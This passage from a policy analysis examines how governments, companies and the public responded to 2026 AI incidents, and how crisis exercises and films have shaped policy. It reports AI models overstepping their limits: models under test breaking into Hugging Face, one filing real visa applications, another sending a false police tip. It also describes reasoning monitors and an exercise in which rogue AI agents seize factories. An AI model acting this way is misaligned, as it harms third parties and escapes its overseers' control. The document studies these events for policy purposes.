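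Some changes dealt directly with what had gone wrong. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but not of the models taking these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever models as capable as those involved use tools in training or testing. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

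This is policy-oriented learning, at least for now, since OpenAI drew specific lessons about a problem and acted on them. But no outside body can enforce the new rules, and the company can drop them when they become too expensive. OpenAI also attributes the stricter safeguards partly to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so it might have adopted some of them without the breach. The changes did not end the trouble, and OpenAI had paused training a second time by late September.

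### A resignation in September

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the AI industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans."

A resignation is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it harms nobody. But Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) found that lawmakers reacted more broadly to the resignation than to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, and that some who spoke up did not often take part in debates about AI rules. Democrats led the calls for regulation, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the Speaker for a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz mentioned a bill on catastrophic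 risks that he was writing with Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar.

The warning did not prompt the Cruz bill, since Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Earlier plans do less to explain why the reaction was so broad. Coxon had worked inside the companies, and his claims spread quickly online. He also spoke after several real incidents, which made his warning more believable than it would have been a year earlier. This fits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that warnings accumulate, although one episode can't show how much each factor contributed.

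Within days, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a slower pace and agreed to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. Carson (2026), who leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, welcomes this in *The people building the most powerful AI* but argues that such oversight should not depend on promises. He also reports that Amodei cited the July breach as one reason to slow down.

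### California's law on auditors

California was the only American government in this sequence to adopt a new law. CIO Dive reported that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and that a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes the bill's author linking it to that week's news about the threat AI posed to humanity.

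McNerney had introduced the bill in February 2025, and the state Senate passed it 31 to 7 in January 2026, before Mythos or any of the summer's incidents. Those events may have helped the bill through its last stages, but they did not produce it. California State Assembly staff recorded support from AI safety groups and opposition from technology trade associations. The bill mainly regulates the people who check AI systems, so it imposes relatively little on developers, as did the measures Governor Newsom signed in 2025.

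### The White House and the reporting of incidents

President Trump had called AI safety risks a "hoax", and in late September he told the United Nations that the United States would reject any international scheme to control AI. But on 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and involve their boards. Trump described this as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

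The accord looks like a modest reform by a dominant coalition under pressure to do more. It came three weeks after Coxon's warning and committed companies to several measures safety advocates had asked for, including outside audits, but gave the government no new powers. No document shows that this was the intention, and the administration had been discussing safety standards with the companies since the June order.

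On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. His statement, which RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) prints in full, tasks the force with keeping America ahead in the technology. The statement does not mention accidents or loss of control, both of which the force had to deal with within days.

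Anthropic disclosed that month that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. When that form did not load, the model found the real one online and used it. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect this until late September.

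The Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must report incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI.

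Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine the limits its operator has set. An event can count even if it harms no outsiders, but not if an attacker tricked the model into misbehaving. The definition avoids the argument over the word "rogue", and the visa applications appear to fit it. The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, investigate root causes and report near-misses, which Leicht had argued would otherwise attract little notice.

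The practices cover training and testing. The Hugging Face breach began at that stage, which the AI Kill Switch Act largely excludes from its definition of an incident. Including it is a plausible sign that officials learned from the summer's events. The October disclosure probably did not prompt the work, since three agencies are unlikely to have written and agreed on such a document in about a week.

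However, developers can ignore the practices. Trump's announcement gave the Super Intelligence Force a coordinating role but no power to punish, so its demand for immediate reports may have little legal force. A duty to report also helps only if companies notice what their models did. Anthropic took about two months to discover the false police tip, and a 15-day deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened that delay. Hoefer adds that a candid report could become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to write down less.

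### Cryptography, with officials informed first

The NSA called for faster adoption of the post-quantum standards on 2 December, three days before Anthropic and OpenAI told the public about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. On 3 December, White House officials met companies that had signed the AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that both sides repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

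This order of events probably reduced the pressure for new rules, since the public learned of the problem and the official remedy at nearly the same time. The government acted to protect computer systems but did not restrict the models that had found the weaknesses.

At the same meeting, the companies accepted deadlines for the accord's promises. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to check whether companies are keeping the accord, but missing one is not illegal.

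Calling a company's cooperation "voluntary" can still understate the government's influence. OpenAI had not planned to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, but did so in June at the White House's request. It had good reason to agree, because the government had just forced a rival's models offline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's approach by December as, in effect, approval before release. But the approach has no statute behind it, so companies can't be sure what the government will demand, and a later president could abandon it.

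### Three federal proposals in December

In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that takes office in January 2027. By 4 December, legislators had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

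The MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the most far-reaching, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

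The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. At the 2026 pace of releases, companies would have put out several generations of models by then.

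The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on developing AI models, including California's SB 53, for three years. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Obernolte had co-written the original FRONTIER Act but had not put his name to the new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Trahan was prepared to proceed without him. Her party had just won the House, so she had less need of Republican votes there. The election therefore explains the change on state laws at least as well as the incidents do, though public concern about AI may have influenced the election too.

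The table lists the year's main responses. "Event" means the event that came before the action or that the action's supporters cited, which is not always the cause.

| Event | Action | Drafted beforehand? | Binding or voluntary | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Executive order on early access to models | Partly, since work had already begun | Voluntary for companies | Signed 2 June |
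| Fable 5 jailbreak, June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | No, Commerce improvised with existing powers | Binding on one company | Lifted 30 June |
| Hugging Face breach, July | AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Would bind large developers | Not law |
| Hugging Face breach, July | FRONTIER Act | Yes, from a June draft | Would bind developers, without federal safety standards | Revised, not law |
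| Hugging Face breach, July | Warner's testing bill | Yes, before OpenAI's disclosure | Testing before release, with voluntary incident reports | Not law |
| Hugging Face breach, July | OpenAI's training pause and monitoring rules | Mostly no | Voluntary | A second pause followed by late September |
| Coxon's warning, September | White House accord | Unclear | Voluntary | First deadline 31 December |
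| Warnings about AI, autumn | California's SB 813 | Yes, introduced in February 2025 | Framework for independent assessors | Signed |
| Anthropic's disclosure, October | Demand for immediate incident reports | Unclear | Legal force doubtful | Process assigned to a Pentagon official |
| Anthropic's disclosure, October | NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Probably | Voluntary | Published |
| Cryptography findings, December | NSA call to upgrade | Yes, the standards existed | A recommendation | Issued 2 December |
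| No single event | MONITOR Act | Unclear | Would require approval before release | Introduced, not law |
| No single event | SAFE AI Act | Unclear | Would bind developers | Discussion draft |

### Whether opponents learned from each other

Some companies and Republicans took positions in 2026 that look like cross-coalition learning, although the dates weaken most of these examples.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, after its models had attacked Hugging Face. But it had already asked for mandatory testing and independent audits on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, so the breach may have strengthened its position but did not create it. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests a mixture of real concern and self-interest, because compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could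 shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. Self-interest explains both requests equally well.

Another strategic explanation is that OpenAI disclosed the breach for publicity. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the July announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The announcement did emphasise how capable the models were. The August account fits this explanation less well, because it revealed that staff had seen warning signs in May, which a company that only wanted to advertise its models would have left out. Holding back its largest training run was also expensive. These facts suggest that OpenAI changed its mind about the danger of its own tests, although it also needed to avoid a second embarrassment.

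Moran is the clearest Republican example. He co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, spoke out after Coxon's warning and in November became co-chair of a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members. But his bill was drafted before the breach became public, so he probably held these views already. Luna and others spoke up on a subject they had said little about before, which is stronger evidence that they were paying attention than that their beliefs had changed. By December, Maloy was the only Republican sponsor of any of the three main proposals.

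The Trump administration moved furthest in practice, from little interest in safety rules to agreed deadlines for outside audits. It still opposed binding limits and described its aim as leading the world in AI. This is close to the coalition framework's prediction that people keep their core beliefs and give way on details.

Other groups found support for what they already believed. Hugging Face had investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the American models it tried first refused to analyse the attackers' code. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies then formed an alliance to promote open tools and cited the breach as evidence that defenders need them.

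The most convincing case of learning involves outside evaluators. After the breach, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate its models' behaviour, and they published their own report. Less than three weeks later, Altman and Amodei agreed to give evaluators continuing access. These events seem to fit the framework's conditions for learning, because technically skilled people examined the same records in a professional setting. But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine, so the inquiry was not fully independent, and Altman and Amodei may not keep their agreement on access.

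The SAFE AI Act could be a better test than anything that happened in 2026 of whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on regulation reflect learning or self-interest. Audits cost large developers relatively little, but liability for a model's unintended actions and a limit on how fast its successors improve would affect these two companies more than most of their rivals. Self-interest would no longer explain their position very well if both supported the liability and the limit, but it would explain nearly all of it if they supported the audits and lobbied against the rest.

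## Public reaction to AI events in surveys and experiments

Even if few politicians changed their minds in 2026, the year's incidents could still have affected policy through voters. Polls on AI often mix three things: whether people worry about it, whether they want more rules for it, and whether it affects their vote. Most Americans were already worried and wanted more rules before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, but far fewer treat AI as a leading issue when they vote.

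### Worry about AI

Much of the rise in worry came before the incidents. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. The share with no opinion fell by seven points, while the share expecting more good fell by four. The rise therefore probably came more from people forming an opinion than from optimists changing their minds.

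Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers a longer period. In late June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years, when ChatGPT was released but no AI disaster occurred.

Much of the worry is about jobs. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier.

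In 2023, a majority of Americans already believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In mid-September 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the poll, between 55% and 65% in each country called human extinction through AI almost certain, or a substantial or moderate risk. On average, 12% chose "almost certain" and about 26% chose "moderate". The 2023 and 2026 questions differ too much to show whether fear had grown.

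The July breach also did not make loss of control the public's main fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most were worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but even more were worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

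Later that month, 64% of 2,140 adults polled by AP-NORC, a survey research centre, said AI was developing too fast, according to the poll summary *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). This may not reflect a change in opinion, because *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) had already found a majority with much the same view in February.

Measuring the effect of the breach would require asking the same question shortly before and shortly after it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a good baseline, having put the same core questions to 1,330 adults in February and March and to 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, so a third round could show how opinion changed afterwards.

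### Support for rules

One poll does have results from before and after both the July breach and the September resignation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025. Only 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more.

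The rise is modest, and its cause is unclear. With about 1,000 people in each poll, sampling error alone could produce a difference of around four points. The ten months between the polls also included the Mythos announcement, the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and an election campaign. The later poll came only weeks after the resignation, so it can't show whether the increase lasted.

| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Was the later reading after the July breach? |
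|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac University) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | No |
| Are you more concerned than excited about AI in daily life? (Pew Research Center) | 37%, 2021 | 52%, June 2026 | No |
| Do you worry that technology could make your job obsolete? (Saad) | 20%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 | Probably |
| Do you want more regulation of AI? (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 | Yes |

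The table paraphrases the questions. The two increases that clearly came before the breach were larger than the one that spanned it, although the questions and periods differ. Nothing here suggests that the incidents sharply changed opinion.

One reason may be that support for regulation was already high. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that in Annenberg's first round, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77% called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). There is limited room for an accident to increase a majority that large, though it could make people who already agree feel more strongly.

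People agree less when asked about specific or costly measures. In the Public First poll, support for pausing the development of more powerful AI ranged from 45% to 51% across the six countries, while 31% to 40% wanted development to continue. Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% against. Fox News found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. In 2021, state legislators from both parties likewise wanted to regulate AI but differed over how.

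People also disagree about who should be responsible. Fox found that slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%). Navigator Research found that people most trusted experts independent of both. The September White House accord, in which companies promised to hire outside auditors, could therefore satisfy some of the demand for regulation without creating a binding rule.

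### How much AI affects votes

AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published a month before the November elections. Among registered voters, 44% said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. Since people could call any number of issues very important, far fewer than 44% may have chosen a candidate because of AI.

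The parties differed more on how important AI was to them than on whether to regulate it. AI was very important to 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates and 34% of those who supported Republicans, a gap of 20 points. In Navigator's October poll, Democrats and Republicans differed by 13 points on wanting more regulation. A Republican legislator may therefore represent voters who favour AI rules but would rarely punish anyone for failing to pass them.

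Data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, had a clearer political effect. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building them nearby, while 8% liked such leaders. Among Republican voters, the split was 44% to 14%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Most opponents of local data centres backed Democrats, although many would probably have done so anyway.

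These results support Leicht and Schneider's expectation that gradual local harms would attract political attention, though not necessarily to loss of control.

### What might change people's minds

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other news. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms, such as bias. Participants remained much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

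This counts against a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing problems. It also suggests that warnings can raise concern even when no accident has happened. But reading a headline in a survey is artificial, and answers given soon afterwards don't show whether the concern lasts or affects how people vote.

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Stories about AI engaged the legislators as effectively as expert information did. The study measured engagement by actions such as clicking on a link, which show attention at most.

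People who already have firm views on AI may be harder to persuade. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast said about AI. They used several language models to break each argument into its premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same subject.

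On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments had incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. Opponents rarely disagreed about current facts. On existential risk and jobs, they mostly disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about whether safeguards can keep up with it. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with new dangers, much as spam filters do. Yampolskiy argues that permanent control of a superintelligence would require extremely complex software to stay free of errors for a century or more. LeCun could accept every detail of the Hugging Face breach and point out that engineers contained it and improved their safeguards,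 while Yampolskiy could point out that the safeguards failed. An accident would bring them closer only if it provided evidence about whether failures remain recoverable as models improve.

Debates about AI companions depend more on values and definitions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, gave figures showing that it reduced loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute them but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the right thing to measure, a disagreement that more data about loneliness would not settle.

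Koçak and colleagues studied what podcast guests said, but the guests are not a sample of the public, and the study did not examine what would change their minds. The software had to infer at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Two people checked its output for 30 speakers.

### How quickly attention can fade

Public concern can fade within months of a shocking event, as American opinion on guns shows. On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. In June, 55% of registered voters told Gallup that gun policy would be extremely important to their vote. By October the figure was 38%, according to The Hill's *Economy, abortion, crime top voters’ concerns before midterms*. The October poll had a margin of error of four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall.

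The view that gun violence is a serious problem lasted longer. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows how many Americans called gun violence a very big problem for the country.

| Date | All adults | Republicans and those who lean Republican | Democrats and those who lean Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 60% | 38% | 81% |
| May 2024 | 49% | 27% | 68% |
| April 2026 | 49% | 27% | 68% |

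Just before Uvalde, the overall figure was 51%. Concern was higher a year later, though other shootings in between may have renewed it. By 2024 it had returned to roughly its earlier level. Concern fell by similar amounts in both parties, so the partisan gap barely changed. A shock can therefore affect both parties without narrowing the gap between them.

Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act within about a month of the Uvalde shooting, while attention was still high. The act tightened background checks for gun buyers under 21 and funded state programmes to take guns from dangerous people. If negotiations had lasted until October, legislators would have faced much less pressure.

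The main bills linked to the July breach did not move that quickly. If attention to AI fades at a similar rate, a vote in 2027 will come too late to benefit from the reaction to any single event in 2026. Repeated incidents could renew attention, but repeated shootings have not kept concern about guns permanently high.

### Whether Congress follows the public

Public concern can affect policy only if policymakers respond to it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested the first step in that response, whether public attention to AI leads to congressional attention. He collected about 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, as well as 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles.

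Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames, or ways of presenting AI: as a source of economic innovation, as an ethical and social problem, and as a competition between countries. He then compared weekly changes in how much each group wrote. One method related the groups' output within the same week while accounting for the trend in each series. A second tested whether one group's posts in the previous two weeks helped predict another's.

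Both methods suggested that the public led Congress. When public posts about AI rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large increase for the period, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages that week. Schiff calculates this as a 22% increase over a baseline of 6.7 a week, but his total averages more than nine a week, which would make the increase about 16%. Congress's influence on public posts was much weaker, at about 2%.

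Public posts about AI and innovation predicted more congressional posts on the same theme. The estimates for ethics and competition were smaller and not statistically significant. Members of Congress posted only about two or three messages a week on ethics, so the test could have missed a real effect.

Congress nevertheless became much more interested in ethics. The share of its AI posts that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half during the three years, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Researchers, campaigners or the press may have influenced that change more than ordinary users did. Schiff's earlier study of federal strategies found that officials paid more attention to AI's economic promise than to its scandals.

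People who post with #AI are not typical citizens, and many probably work in the industry. An event could also prompt both the public and Congress to write about AI in the same week, which would look like the public influencing Congress. Schiff acknowledges that his method leaves out focusing events and cannot establish causation. He also cites research by Barberá and colleagues on 100 policy topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities.

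### From opinion to votes in Congress

Even if public attention influences what members of Congress post, those posts don't show that public opinion produced a rule. To show that, researchers would need to find legislators who supported a particular measure because their voters wanted it. The national polls cannot show this, because their questions are mostly about "more regulation" rather than a bill with specific costs.

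Neither party has a clear electoral reason to take the lead. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A party that passed an AI law might win over some of that 39%, or it might get no credit from them.

A better test will be possible once the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Researchers could ask voters in many districts about the liability rules and development limits in the SAFE AI Act, then see how their representatives vote. If support in a district predicted votes even among members of the same party, that would be good evidence that opinion mattered. If party and industry donations predicted votes just as well without data on district opinion, the polls would be of little use in predicting what Congress is likely to adopt.

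## Crisis exercises, demonstrations and fictional scenarios

Voters influence AI policy slowly, if at all. Organisers of crisis exercises try to influence it more directly by putting the officials who would handle an AI disaster through an imaginary one. Filmmakers, forecasters and at least one AI company have tried to get a similar effect with stories and demonstrations. Since none of these is a focusing event, any effect on policy has to come from what people learn or feel during the imaginary crisis.

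### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers and talk through a crisis that a facilitator reveals in stages, called turns. Nobody touches a real network. Notetakers record what the participants argue about, what information they ask for and what they wish somebody had prepared.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions that RAND Europe, part of an American research organisation, held with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had some influence over the model's developer because it had publicly backed and funded the company, but acting against the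 company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national champion. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

The officials spent much of their time debating what they were facing, because nobody had agreed beforehand when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. They had no independent way to check the developer's account of its model's risks. They didn't know which public systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. Afterwards they wanted agreed thresholds, their own technical experts, a review of cyberdefences and a regular flow of information from developers. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence.

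Officials only expressed these priorities in a discussion, which puts them below even the "proposal" step of the policy ladder. Shamir and colleagues list no later policy among their findings. There was little time for one, since the scenario drew on an international safety report from February 2026 and the results came out on 1 July. Ten days later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If the three governments now adopt crisis thresholds, it will be hard to tell whether the exercise or the breach persuaded them. It would help to compare them with similar European governments that experienced the breach but didn't take part in the exercise.

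### Robot Insurgency and Intelligence Rising

RAND's American researchers had already used the same two-turn format for a more extreme crisis. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants play the senior members of the US National Security Council. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

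The researchers ran this scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times in 2025. Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to mobilise forces to prevent a move against Taiwan if China had attacked, but they needed China's help to lock down networks within days if an AI had. They therefore looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. They also wanted a channel to Beijing set up in advance, backup systems for food, finance and health care, and a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them.

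Smith and colleagues expect American policy on very advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, and they want the government to be better prepared when one arrives. They do not present the exercise as a way to frighten officials into passing laws. Robot Insurgency therefore assumes that governments wait for a shock before acting, and does not test whether they do.

The results also depend on who took part. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations and 17 were current or former government officials. One run had no analysts, and another had 11 analysts and a single official. The emphasis on finding the culprit arose partly because the first turn withheld the culprit's identity. A better test would be to tell some groups quickly and reliably who was responsible, then see whether they made better decisions. Smith and colleagues proposed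 something similar for later runs.

Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, has a longer record. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In the original tabletop version, two teams played states and two played technology companies. Each turn, a team divided its research effort and chose up to two policy actions, which it could keep secret. A facilitator then decided what happened.

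Gruetzemacher and colleagues identify twelve patterns that recurred across games. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams stole one another's AI secrets, and blocs usually formed along national lines. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and easy to cheat on. Government policy tended to be slow and reactive, even when the same cycle of new technology and new problems repeated several times in one game.

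That last pattern is weak evidence that governments act only after harm. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and limiting each team to two policies a turn slows governments further. AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups arranged most of the games, and no government bodies are listed among the organizers. The three facilitators who supplied the lessons had also helped design the game and written the paper, and they had completed records for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations.

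After running the games, the facilitators reported that they worried much more that a race could lead to war, and that they were more willing to accept a Chinese lead if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. This is a rare report of people revising strategic beliefs because of a simulation. But the facilitators had decided the outcomes of many of the moves that persuaded them, so their new views may partly reflect their own assumptions.

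### Eligible Receiver and *WarGames*

Determining whether a simulated shock can change policy requires looking at older cases whose consequences are known. The exercise most often credited with a lasting change is Eligible Receiver 97, held from 9 to 13 June 1997. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of briefing slides, calls it the first large exercise to test the response to an attack on American information systems.

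In the exercise, a National Security Agency team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, and broke into real Pentagon networks. Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016) recounts that the defence secretary had to give written consent, and that lawyers allowed the team to use only equipment and software that anyone could buy. The team still seriously disrupted military command systems. One of its leaders later said it had used only about 30% of what it could have used. Other participants acted out a hijacking at sea.

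Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, writes that the exercise's results "led directly" to what became US Cyber Command. The first step was a joint task force on defending computer networks, which the Pentagon set up in December 1998. But in early 1998, after the exercise and before that decision, intruders broke into military computers in an incident that investigators named Solar Sunrise. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force* (2019) credits both events and describes the real attack as confirming what the exercise had found. Most likely, the Pentagon learned what was wrong from the exercise, and the attack made a solution harder to postpone.

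The Pentagon could also reorganise itself without persuading Congress. Even so, the Navy objected to giving the new task force automatic control over Navy systems in an emergency, and to a draft that reserved the top two posts for the Air Force. A licensing law for AI developers would face stronger opponents with more ways to block it.

Some retellings exaggerated what the exercise showed. The Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* reported that the team had penetrated computers controlling the electricity grids of major cities. Martelle claims only that the team showed it could compromise civilian networks. According to the newspaper, the vulnerability was "theoretical" until investigators found that hackers apparently based in Russia had stolen military research.

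A film may have had a comparable effect on Ronald Reagan. In June 1983, he watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs whether this could happen. A week later, the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

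The president's question makes this link more credible than most stories about influential films. But specialists had been warning about networked computers since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware of RAND, had advised the screenwriters. In the summer of 1983, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee also broke into dozens of real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film probably mattered mainly because it brought an old expert warning to the president, who could order a review. The resulting directive gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers, but Congress soon narrowed that role, giving a civilian agency responsibility for most civilian government computers in 1987.

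In both cases, officials checked the imaginary crisis against real systems and found a weakness. Real intrusions followed within a year, and the person or department responsible had the authority to act. Supporters of AI exercises who cite these cases as proof that simulation works are therefore relying on cases where real events and unusually simple decision-making also played a part.

### Gaps that officials knew about

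Other exercises exposed serious weaknesses that governments had not fixed when a similar disaster arrived.

| Exercise | Imagined crisis | Real crisis | What officials had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
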